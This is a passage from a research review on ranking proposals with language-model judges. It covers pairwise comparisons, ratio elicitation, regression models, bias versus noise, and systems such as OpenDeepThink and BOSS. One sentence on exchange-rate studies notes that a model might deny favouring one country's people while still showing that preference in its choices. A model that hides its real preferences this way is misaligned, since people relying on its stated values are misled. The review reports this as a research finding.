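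Benchmarks are often too small for this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered a case where one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Detecting this difference reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the reference, that means about 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. They recommend a middling reference, and advise against using a reference for three or fewer models. If it isn't clear which item is middling, a round of direct scores can identify a candidate.

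Son, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Arena-Lite*, argue for comparing models' answers directly with each other in a knockout tournament instead of with a reference answer. A knockout takes one fewer comparison than checking every answer against a reference, and it requires no reference answers. In simulations and in tests with a real judge, the tournament ranked models more reliably with fewer comparisons, even with smaller datasets or weaker judges.

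This advantage may not carry over to a set of single proposals. A benchmark can run a new knockout for every prompt, so each model is compared hundreds of times, but a set of single proposals gets only one knockout, in which half of the items are compared only once. A fixed reference is also convenient when items keep arriving, since the user can place each new item by comparing it only with the reference.

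### Scoring everything, then comparing the leaders

A user who cares mainly about the best items can score every item and compare only those near the top. For 1,000 proposals, scoring each one and comparing every pair of the top 50 in both orders takes 3,450 calls. With Fable 5.2 that would cost $51.20, while comparing all pairs would cost $15,984.

Scoring first risks eliminating a good proposal before any comparison. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality and both are normally distributed. The best of the 1,000 proposals then has about an 81% chance of making the top 50, 92% for the top 100 and 98% for the top 200. Comparing every pair of 200 proposals takes 19,900 comparisons, but comparing each proposal with ten others at random takes only 1,000. Running those 1,000 in both orders would bring the total cost to $44, less than comparing every pair of the top 50.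 If the scores cluster at a few values, many proposals may tie at the cut-off, and the user should keep all of them.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one model, SCoRa. SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral item, and estimates that item's latent score along with the others. The ratings therefore still affect the estimated scores after the comparisons begin. They also provide a zero point, since an item above the neutral one has a favourable score.

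They tested the model on 100 simulated items, with budgets measured in ratings. In the first test, they chose pairs at random and weighted all items equally. In the others, they collected ratings first and were then more likely to compare items with high estimated scores. An item's weight in these later tests grew exponentially with its true score, so success depended mostly on the top items.

| Test | Price of one comparison, in ratings | Budgets, in ratings | Result |
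|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 | 10 to 100,000 | No gain from mixing; comparisons slightly ahead |
| Leaders favoured, graded answers | 3 | 500, 1,000 and 1,500 | A mix was best |
| Leaders favoured, two-way answers | 8 | 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 | A mix was best |
| The same, with items in five known clusters | 8 | 10,000, 20,000 and 100,000 | A mix was best |

Mixing ratings and comparisons helped most in the last test. With a budget of 100,000, the weighted correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either kind alone and over 0.9 for a mix. The split made little difference as long as each kind received at least a tenth of the budget.

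However, that budget is very large for 100 items. Half of it covers 6,250 comparisons, more than the 4,950 possible pairs, and the other half covers 500 ratings per item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one person can't realistically give many independent ratings of the same item, and repeated scores from one language model have the same problem. The costs they assign to ratings and comparisons also reflect human effort. In the Fable 5.2 example, a comparison costs only 1.3 times as much as a score, so there is less reason to replace comparisons with scores. The tests support using scores to find the top items, but they don't show how few comparisons a language model would then need.

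A user who cares about borderline items can instead drop the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. In a simulation by Haak and Schaer, doing this round by round, starting after the eighth round, cut the number of comparisons from 12,000 to 4,759 and lowered the correlation with the true order from 0.92 to 0.89.

### Training a scorer on comparisons

Comparisons can also serve as training material for a smaller model that then scores items one at a time. Licht and colleagues tried this with comparisons that people had made. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the results. For a pair in which text h beat text l, it is

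loss = −ln[ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(h) − r(l))) ]

where r(h) and r(l) are the model's scores for the two texts. The part in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability that h wins. If both texts have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the winner is one point ahead and rises to 1.31 if the loser is. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the average loss.

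The ordinary Bradley–Terry model fits a separate latent score for every item. A trained scorer predicts each score from the item's text, so it can also score items that have never been compared. Licht and colleagues tested such a scorer on texts that appeared in none of the training comparisons. The table shows Spearman correlations between the human scale and the scores from DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model from 2021.

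| Training pairs | Fear in survey answers | Negativity of advertisements | Grandstanding in hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All available | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| None: best large model with direct scoring | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

With 2,000 pairs, the small model ranked two of the three sets better than the best large model did, but its distances were less accurate. Its typical error was 0.19 to 0.22, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the best direct scoring. More pairs didn't always help. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 on the survey answers with 500 pairs and 0.83 with all of them.

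Training on pairs also worked better than training on latent scores fitted to those pairs, and the latent scores needed more data. Licht and colleagues found no consistent difference between training on a well-connected comparison graph and a disconnected one, probably because the scorer can relate texts by their content even if no chain of comparisons links them.

A scorer is worth training only if the user has many items to judge by the same criterion. Even without the cost of training, making 2,000 comparisons in both orders with Fable 5.2 would cost $64, as much as scoring about 5,300 proposals directly. A new criterion requires new comparisons, and the scorer may be inaccurate on proposals unlike those in its training set.

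#### A scale built by language models

*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* replaced the human comparisons with votes by five language models. In its main test, each item combined a request to an AI assistant with a profile of a person, and the task was to predict how harmful that person would find the request. The models compared each of the 9,789 items with about 40 others. Half of these had the same person and a different request, and half had the same request and a different person. This produced 195,160 pairs, or 0.4% of those possible, and took 975,800 calls because each model judged every pair.

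They turned the votes into Elo ratings and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. The model first learned to give each item's place on the scale as a digit from 0 to 9. They then trained it with the pairwise loss, using the probability-weighted average of the digits as each item's score. A batch of 16 items supplies up to 120 training pairs, although the model reads each item only once.

The trained model's average error in predicting individual people's ratings was 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on human ratings instead of the models' votes gave an error of 0.164, and the best prompted model, Kimi K3, had an error of 0.168. These differences are within the margin of error, so the trained model, which needs one short run per item, matched a far larger model. Training on the digits alone gave an error of 0.196, which suggests that the pairwise stage added useful detail.

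For the test mentioned earlier, on people's reactions to news, the table shows how often each method put two records in the same order as the people's own ratings. Ties count as half right.

| Method | Judge | How activated the person felt | How much in control | How positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| Direct scoring | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
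| Comparing | GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Comparing | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Comparing | Five judges | 70.6% | 75.2% | 78.5% |

The five judges together beat the better direct scorer by 2.0 to 4.6 percentage points, but they made many more judgements. Each judge made about 47 comparisons per record, so the five made about 235. The table also compares five judges with single scorers, whose whole-number scores from 1 to 7 often tie. Averaging five models' direct scores would have taken far fewer judgements and might have closed part of the gap.

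In a separate test on 2,994 items, accuracy at identifying harmful content peaked at 58 comparisons per item and was within half a point of that peak from 53 onward. That is several times the 10 to 20 that were enough in the sparse designs described earlier. The use of Elo ratings may be part of the reason, because in every setting that Haak and Schaer simulated, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once ranked items better than Elo did.

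## What if the question is how much better, and not only which is better?

In the methods described so far, the judge picks the better item, and the gap between two items' latent scores reflects how reliably the judge tells them apart, not how much more one is worth. Suppose one grant would vaccinate 1,000 children and another 1,001. A careful judge picks the second grant every time, so the fitted gap between them is very large, yet the second is worth only 0.1% more. Someone dividing money among projects needs the ratio of the projects' values.

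In a ratio comparison, the judge directly states the ratio between two items' values, for example that A is 50 times as valuable as B. If B is 100 times as valuable as C, then A is 5,000 times as valuable as C. If the judge makes no errors, N − 1 ratio comparisons that connect all N items are enough to place every item on one scale, with one item as the unit.

García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira (2025) collect the N − 1 answers through a knockout tournament in *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making*. They ask for differences but note that the method also works with ratios. In their example, a colleague put *Back to the Future* two units ahead of *The Matrix* and four units ahead of *The Batman*. This implies that *The Matrix* is two units ahead of *The Batman*, a pair the colleague was not asked to compare. The resulting scale is always perfectly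 consistent, but only because none of the answers can be checked against the others, so the data would not reveal a mistake such as the colleague saying four but meaning one.

### The utility function extractor

Asking for more than N − 1 ratios makes such mistakes visible. Nuño Sempere's *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes a web application, the utility function extractor, that shows a person two items and asks how many times as valuable the first is as the second. It chooses the pairs by merge sort, so the answers can't form a cycle.

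The ratios can still contradict each other. In Sempere's example, a user rated one document 50 times as valuable as a forum comment, and a second document 100 times as valuable as the first. That implies the second document is worth 5,000 comments, but when the user compared the two directly, they put the ratio at about 1,000. The order of the three items is consistent, but the two estimates of how much more valuable the second document is than the comment differ by a factor of about five.

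Sempere acknowledges that comparing every item with one fixed reference would be simpler. But this would hide such contradictions, and a different reference might produce different values.

### Six researchers and 15 documents

Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* reports a test of the application. Six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents. These ranged from an online forum comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory.

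The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. For Fin Moorhouse, the most valuable document was worth about 126,000 (10^5.1) times as much as the least valuable. For Gavin Leech, the ratio was about four trillion (10^12.6). The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Large ratios aren't necessarily mistakes. In the discussion below the report, one commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between the book *Superintelligence* and a short wiki entry. The commenter argued that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, covered a subject over 1,000 times more important, and made 1,000 times as many new points.

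The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers along one path of comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin's direct answer was 33 times. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair of documents, one path implied a ratio of 10 and another implied 50,000.

Sempere combined conflicting routes by taking the geometric mean of their ratios, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. If three routes from B to A give ratios of 60, 20 and 25, the estimate is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

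In a follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), researchers valued nine grants using ranges instead of single numbers. They valued each grant once with the extractor and once by comparing it with a reference grant of the same kind, then comparing that reference grant with a larger yardstick, one year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The same person's two 90% ranges for a grant often did not overlap, so the estimates were far less certain than the researchers thought.

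After an hour of discussion, their estimates mostly agreed. Sempere treats this agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, because people may converge by sharing knowledge or by giving in to social pressure. The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours of people's time, including time spent organising it, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. For important decisions, Sempere recommends modelling step by step how a grant would have its effect.

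### Moss's regression model

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, replaces the averaging of routes with a standard statistical method. If items i and j have true values ηᵢ and ηⱼ, the judge's stated ratio is the true ratio multiplied by a random error. Taking natural logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

log(stated ratio) = βᵢ − βⱼ + σε

Here β is the logarithm of an item's value, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ measures how inconsistent the judge is. One item's β is fixed at zero to set the unit. If the comparison graph is connected, ordinary linear regression finds the values that best fit all the answers.

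For the answers of 50, 100 and 1,000 in Sempere's example, the regression spreads the contradiction evenly by changing each ratio by a factor of 1.71, the cube root of five. The first two ratios fall to 29.2 and 58.5, and the third rises to 1,710. The ratios now agree, since 29.2 × 58.5 is about 1,710.

Moss applied the model to the six researchers' answers. For four of them, σ was between 0.86 and 0.93, which means that a typical answer was off by a factor of about 2.4 or 2.5. σ was 1.04 for Moorhouse (a factor of 2.8) and 2.22 for Leech (a factor of about nine). Removing four outlying answers lowered Leech's σ to 0.87, so Moss recommends robust regression, which gives outliers less weight.

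Moss was impressed by how well the researchers agreed, while Sempere had worried about "garbage in, garbage out". Moss's measure of agreement, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly, was 0.70 for the whole group and ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 between pairs of researchers. Both reactions are reasonable. The documents differ in value by many orders of magnitude, so two people can disagree by a factor of ten and still agree well on a logarithmic scale, but that factor of ten would matter a great deal to someone dividing a budget.

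The individual values also remain very uncertain. The 95% interval for the value Leech placed on Shannon's work ran from 135 to about 150,000 times the value of *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures fail when they become targets. When the results from all six researchers were combined, the interval was narrower but still ran from 44 to 10,740 times that paper's value.

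Moss advises judges not to aim for consistency. A judge who works out each new answer from earlier ones adds no information and makes the errors dependent on each other. For the same reason, Moss sees no statistical need for an algorithm that prevents cycles.

### How errors build up over 15 items

The arithmetic below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose there are 15 items and each stated ratio is typically off by a factor of 2, or 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, their total on that scale grows with the square root of the number of links, so a path of L links is typically off by a factor of 2^√L. For a chain of 14 links, that is 2^3.74, or about 13. The last column uses the factor of 2.4 that was common among the six researchers.

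| Design | Comparisons | Typical error, factor of 2 per answer | Typical error, factor of 2.4 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, between its two ends | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Knockout, between items seven links apart | 14 | 6.3 | 10 |
| One reference item, between any two others | 14 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Random pairs | 36 | about 1.7 | about 1.9 |
| All pairs | 105 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The first three designs use the same number of comparisons, and the reference item does best because any two other items are only two links apart. The chain's figure is its worst case, and two items picked at random from the chain are off by a factor of about 5. The row for random pairs uses the earlier formula for random designs, with 36 comparisons because Leech gave 36 answers.

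Most of these figures depend on errors being independent. If the judge overstates every step up the chain by 20%, the errors compound, and the ratio between the ends is too large by a factor of 1.2^14, or about 13, even without random error. If the judge overrates one item against every opponent, comparing all pairs won't correct that either.

The calculation also assumes that the reference is equally easy to compare with every item. The ratio between a forum comment and the founding text of information theory may be much harder to judge than the ratio between two similar documents. Suppose comparisons between neighbours in a chain are off by a factor of 1.3, while comparisons with the reference are off by a factor of 5. The ratio between the two ends of the chain is then off by a factor of 2.7, while the ratio between two items compared through the reference is off by a factor of almost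 10. The user would need a rough ranking beforehand to build such a chain.

### Relative value functions

In 2023, Ozzie Gooen, one of the six researchers, proposed storing ratios in a relative value function, a piece of code that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. It is mainly a format for estimates, and people or models still have to supply the judgements.

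The proposal addresses a problem with expressing everything in one unit, which can make the ratio between two items look more uncertain than it is. Suppose someone estimates that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and $5 between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the value of money in general, which affects both amounts equally, so the ratio is close to 5. But if a list stores only the two ranges, $5 appears to be worth anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000 times as much as $1.

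A relative value function avoids this by storing how the items depend on each other. In Gooen's example, a 0.001% chance of death is as bad as losing between $10 and $10,000, and a 0.005% chance is 4.7 to 5 times as bad. The computer draws many random values for each uncertain quantity and uses the same draws wherever that quantity appears. When it divides the dollar cost of the larger risk by that of the smaller one, draw by draw, the uncertainty they share cancels out, leaving a ratio of 4.7 to 5 even though each cost is uncertain by a factor of about 1,000.

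For 1,000 items, about 1,000 lines of code can generate all 499,500 ratios, so the author doesn't have to write down every pair. But the simplest version of the code recalculates every item for each question, which becomes impractical for large sets.

Commenters questioned whether a table of ratios adds anything to an ordinary list of values, since one row seems enough to reconstruct the whole table. Gooen replied that the list is enough only if it also records how the uncertainties are correlated, and in practice such lists almost never do.

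Another commenter expected contradictions, such as valuing an apple and a banana at five cherries each but an apple at two bananas. Gooen answered that code makes it easy to produce consistent tables. That is true, but a function built from the minimum number of relationships is consistent because, like García-Zamora and colleagues' tournament, it has no extra answers that could reveal a mistake.

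Commenters also disagreed about where the numbers would come from. One thought the hard part was estimating the joint distribution. Another replied that linear regression had solved estimation by 1952. The first objected that regression gives an expected value for each item, not a joint distribution. Regression does show the errors that estimates share because they rely on the same comparisons. But it doesn't show that two items' values depend on the same unknown fact, such as how bad a risk of death is, so someone still has to add that.

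The same commenter pointed out that values depend on context, since $5 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Gooen agreed that items need precise definitions but argued that ratios depend less on context, because $5 is worth roughly five times as much as $1 to almost anyone.

Ratios also don't work well when an item's value might be zero or negative. Sempere had this problem with the grants, because researchers thought some of them might have done harm and a geometric mean requires positive numbers. In such cases, Gooen suggests returning a joint distribution of the two items' values instead of a single ratio.

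### When language models supply the ratios

Deep Funding, a scheme for dividing money among software projects that support the Ethereum blockchain, has used ratios from both people and models. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that in a trial with about 650 comparisons, the jurors' median ratio was 5, while the scale that best fitted all the answers implied a median of 1.8. The report concludes that jurors exaggerated differences, but disagreement among them may explain part of the gap. If three jurors say A is five times as valuable as B and two say the reverse, the geometric mean is 1.4, even if nobody exaggerates.

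*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* found no cycles in any individual juror's order, but found contradictory ratios. A juror might rate A three times as valuable as B, and B twice as valuable as C, but A only twice as valuable as C instead of six times. Sempere also found that the order was sound but the distances were unreliable.

Language models did no better when the developer of Verdict, the scheme's voting tool, had them imitate the most active jurors. The models tended to choose option A and to answer with round ratios such as 5. The developer then gave the model a ratio calculated from existing ratings and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. The answers became more consistent but mostly repeated the existing ratings.

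A second system estimated how much each project owes to the other software it uses, called its dependencies. The 98 projects had 5,314 dependencies, or about 54 each. For a project with N dependencies, a model judged about 5N random pairs, or about 270 of the 1,431 possible pairs when N is 54. The prompt made the model argue for each side before naming a winner and a ratio. The developer fitted the weights with a method that limits the influence of outliers, much as Moss recommends.

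Several maintainers of these projects said the system identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case, and they typically corrected four to seven entries. But they saw the model's weights before giving their own, which may have influenced them. The prompt also suggested ratios of 2 to 5 for similar dependencies and up to 10,000 for extreme cases, so the distances partly reflect the prompt's wording.

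#### Testing the ratios for contradictions

The analytic hierarchy process, a decision method from the 1970s, has a standard test for contradictory ratios. Judges compare criteria, such as price and reliability, on a scale from 1 to 9. The consistency ratio measures how much their answers contradict each other, from 0 for perfect consistency to about 1 for random answers, and the usual limit is 0.1. With three criteria, that limit allows a direct answer to differ from the one implied by the other two by a factor of about 2.8, so Sempere's example, where they differ by a factor of 5, would fail.

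*CritLens* (2026), a system for choosing products from reviews, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fill in 117 tables of such ratios for 20 kinds of decision. Only 67 tables (57.3%) passed the test. The scale may be part of the problem. If A is five times as important as B, and B is five times as important as C, the consistent answer for A and C is 25, which the scale doesn't allow. Software then changed the ratios as little as it could until every table passed. This removes contradictions but doesn't show that the new ratios are right.

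People struggle with this task too. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) trained pairs of law students to weigh criteria for legal questions, but discarded 12 of 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent.

Repeating the questions may not make the answers consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, using differences in dollars instead of ratios. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $260 for a hotel room listed at $200, and up to $330 for one listed at $250. The second room is then the better deal by $20, so the model should also estimate that the second room's price could rise by $20 before the traveller became indifferent between the two. Ford and colleagues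 found large contradictions between such estimates, especially between valuations of single items and comparisons of pairs. Averaging repeated calls reduces random variation, but the contradictions persist in the averages, so no single scale can fit them.

#### Getting distances without asking for ratios

One alternative is to ask only which item matters more and assign the ratio by a fixed rule. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Not All Criteria Matter* to weight the criteria in a scoring rubric. A model compares every pair of criteria in both orders, which takes 90 calls for ten criteria. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion counts as a fixed number of times as important as the other. Otherwise, the two count as equal. The resulting weights matched human preferences between answers better than equal weights or weights that a model assigned directly.

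The distances still depend on the number the researchers choose. If they choose 2 and the model ranks three criteria in a clear order, the weights are 49%, 31% and 20%, whether the first criterion is slightly or vastly more important than the others.

Another approach is to vary the quantities and infer the ratio from the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted latent scores to outcomes such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, then calculated how much of one good was worth a given amount of another. These exchange rates can differ from what a model says openly. For example, it could deny valuing one country's people above another's but still show that preference in its choices. This method needs several quantities of each item, so it suits lives or dollars better than research proposals, which can't be doubled or halved.

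## How precise does the ranking need to be?

How precise a ranking needs to be depends on the decision it supports. Suppose proposals A to E are worth 90, 89, 88, 60 and 59 points, and there is money to fund two. The best choice, A and B, is worth 179 points. One judge ranks the proposals C, B, A, E, D. This ranking has a Spearman correlation of only 0.5 with the true one, but its top two, C and B, are worth 177 points. Another judge ranks them A, D, B, C, E. The correlation is higher, at 0.7, but the top two, A and D, are worth only 150 points.

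*Minimax Optimal Simple Regret in Two-Armed Best-Arm Identification* (2024) notes that when choosing between two items, the average loss is the gap between them multiplied by the chance of picking the worse one. Mistakes are most likely when the gap is small, which is also when the loss from a mistake is smallest. The table assumes that the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 points and that errors follow a normal curve.

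| True gap | Chance of picking the worse item | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 46% | 0.46 points |
| 7.5 points | 23% | 1.70 points |
| 20 points | 2.3% | 0.46 points |
| 30 points | 0.1% | 0.04 points |

The average loss is greatest when the true gap is about three-quarters of the standard error, and it is then 17% of the standard error. With a standard error of 10 points, the user loses at most 1.7 points on average, whatever the true gap.

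A similar rule holds for picking the top few of many items. If true quality and the judge's scores are jointly normal, recovery equals the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.75 gives three-quarters of the possible gain. Landesberg's main benchmark roughly fits this rule. The correlation between scores and quality was 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and recovery was 21.0%.

A method can often miss the best item and still choose one that is nearly as good. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, simulated a judge that states how many times as good one item is as another. In their noisiest setting, a typical answer was off by a factor of about 1.6. With 45 of the 105 possible comparisons of 15 items, their method found the best item 65.2% of the time, and using all 105 raised this only to 67.5%. When the method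 could stop before the 45th comparison, the item it chose was worth 3.6% less than the best item on average.

### Random noise and steady bias

More questions reduce only the part of a judge's error that varies from call to call. If k is the number of calls per item, then

squared error = bias² + variance / k

Bias here means an error that stays the same on every call, such as overrating a particular proposal because it is long. An error that raises every item's score equally doesn't change the ranking. The table shows two invented judges, each with random noise of 10 points per call.

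| Calls per item | Typical error with a bias of 7.5 points | Typical error with a bias of 3.75 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Three calls to the less biased judge give a lower error than any number of calls to the more biased one. After five calls to the more biased judge, the squared error is 76, of which bias accounts for 56. Another five calls would reduce the error by 10, while halving the bias would reduce it by 42, so finding a better judge or prompt is more worthwhile than making more calls.

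Repeating calls to a judge shows how noisy its verdicts are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a majority vote needs 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the same judge's verdict over 50 repeats. That verdict can still be wrong if the judge is biased, and measuring the bias requires items of known quality.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error in language models that judged their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems. Their ranking error is the share of pairs in which a wrong solution scores at least as high as a correct one. If the judge gets a pair wrong with probability p, they count p² as squared bias and p(1 − p) as variance, which add up to p. For example, a pair that the judge gets wrong 90% of the time contributes 0.81 of squared bias and 0.09 of variance.

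Two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each scored 128 solutions per problem in random groups of four. Going from 10 to 20 rounds doubled the number of calls and cut the variance by 19% to 28%, but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. At 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers estimate that bias would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

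Changing the judge helped much more. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen's solutions, instead of Qwen judging its own, the ranking error after 20 rounds fell from 0.17 to 0.07 in maths and from 0.23 to 0.13 in coding. The share of problems where the top-ranked solution was correct rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in maths and from 57.0% to 71.6% in coding.

Changing the prompt can also remove a bias. One maths problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. A wrong solution assumed that all three were greater than 1, and GPT-OSS-20B gave it 10 out of 10 on 19 of 20 separate calls. Averaging those 20 scores would have made the mistake look more certain. When the model scored the same solution in random groups of four, its average score fell to 2.6. In one of those groups, another solution reached a different answer, which led the model to identify the unjustified assumption.

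Using several judges can help if their biases differ. Qwen3.5-4B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B had almost the same amount of bias on the coding problems, yet they disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that consistent differences between judges account for most of the variance in benchmark scores, and proposes rotating the judges, which costs no more per item than using one. Rotation suits benchmarks, where each model answers many prompts. If each item is a single proposal, every judge would have to score every proposal, because otherwise the proposals assigned to a lenient judge would have an advantage.

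### Systems that accept a coarse order

#### Borderline conference papers

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* tested its plan for assigning extra reviewers on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared each paper with about 40 randomly chosen others, which took 20,000 comparisons and cost about $120. Comparing all 499,500 pairs at the same price would have cost about $3,000.

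The researchers marked the 30% of papers closest to the acceptance threshold in the model's ranking. Of these, 41% were also borderline according to the human decisions and scores, compared with 30% of papers chosen at random. At a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, using the ranking would put 990 more reviews on borderline papers than assigning them at random.

The researchers estimate that an extra review changes the decision 2.4 percentage points more often for a borderline paper than for others, which gives about 24 improved decisions. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.3 to 4.5 points, or 3 to 45 decisions. The estimate is also indirect, because it comes from removing existing reviews instead of adding new ones. With a bulk discount, the ranking would cost about $1,800, or $75 per improved decision.

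Most of the comparisons added little accuracy. With 5 comparisons per paper, a randomly chosen accepted paper ranked above a rejected one 65.2% of the time. This rose to 68.6% with 10 comparisons, 70.1% with 20 and 70.8% with 40. Other sparse designs level off in the same way. Going from 20 to 40 comparisons per paper cost about $60 and added 0.7 percentage points.

Giving the judge more to read may be a better use of the money. In a trial with 100 papers and a band of 20%, the overlap with human judgements was about 0.40 when the judge was given full texts and 0.30 when it was given only abstracts. Full texts cost more per comparison, so the researchers suggest comparing abstracts first and using full texts only for papers near the threshold.

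#### OpenDeepThink

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, use a rough ranking to improve a model's answers to hard problems. The model writes 20 candidate solutions and then repeats these steps three times:

1. It compares each candidate with four random others and explains what is wrong with each.
2. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the candidates.
3. The bottom quarter drops out. The model rewrites the rest using the criticisms, and the top quarter also stays in its original form.

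In a final round, the model compares each candidate with ten others, and the top-ranked one becomes the answer. The process takes about 285 calls per problem, of which 220 are comparisons. Comparing every pair in each round would take 760. The four-opponent rounds can be rough because they only sort the candidates into quarters, while the final round has to pick a single winner.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 61% of 192 programming problems with a single attempt and 83% with this method. On the hardest third, its success rate rose from 11% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute 25 points of that 39-point gain to better candidates and 14 to choosing well among them. On 73 problems from the contest site Codeforces, the improvement was equivalent to 405 Elo points. Each problem took about 27 minutes, with all calls in each round running in parallel.

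The extra calls alone don't explain the gain. When the model instead used 300 calls per problem to revise each candidate six times and score it eight times, it solved 41% of the hardest problems, even though its candidates were almost as good on average.

Repeated selection also amplifies the judge's bias. On 82 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3% after two rounds of rewriting. It rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, where correct answers are harder to recognise. That last group had only eight questions, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

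#### BOSS

Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, give a model a fixed number of tokens per question and make comparisons compete with new attempts for them. After each attempt, BOSS chooses between three actions:

- If one answer is clearly the most common, it returns that answer.
- If recent attempts keep producing new answers, it makes another attempt.
- If new answers have become rare but none dominates, it spends the remaining tokens on comparing the answers it already has.

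BOSS compares distinct answers rather than individual attempts, so if ten attempts reach three different answers, there are only three pairs to compare. It compares each pair up to three times in random order and takes the majority verdict.

With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 4,000 tokens, BOSS averaged 60.5% on four reasoning benchmarks, while three rival methods scored between 58.6% and 59.1%. When Chang and colleagues used the same attempts and changed only how the model chose among them, taking the most common answer scored 58.4% and selecting with BOSS scored 60.5%. The comparisons corrected 25.1% of the cases where the most common answer was wrong but the right one was among the attempts, and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.2% of the cases where the most common answer was right.

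BOSS used 3,947 of the 4,000 tokens on average, so it can improve results within a budget but doesn't save tokens. At about 2,500 tokens, a method that only decides when to stop making attempts scored 58.6%, slightly above BOSS's 58.4%. At about 3,850 tokens, BOSS led a method with a fixed schedule of comparisons by 1.4 points. Comparisons were therefore worth the tokens only after the model had made enough attempts. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a stronger judge could shift that point.

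### Spending calls where the judge is least steady

A judge may give one item the same score every time and another a 3, a 7 and a 5. Scoring both equally often wastes calls on the first. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give each new call to the item with the highest ratio of score variance to calls so far. With a budget of B calls, item i ends up with about

nᵢ = B × σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_N²)

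where σᵢ² is the variance of its scores. Suppose three proposals have variances of 4, 1 and 1, and there are 12 calls. With four calls each, the average scores have variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The rule gives the proposals 8, 2 and 2 calls, which makes all three variances 0.5.

The rule lowers the worst error but not the average, since the three variances add up to 1.5 either way. The two totals are equal for any set of variances. Allocating calls in proportion to the standard deviations minimises the average squared error. Here that means 6, 3 and 3 calls, which lowers the total to 1.33.

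In practice the variances are unknown, so the method first scores every item the same number of times to estimate them. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 8B, scored each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, and the method drew its scores from these stored results.

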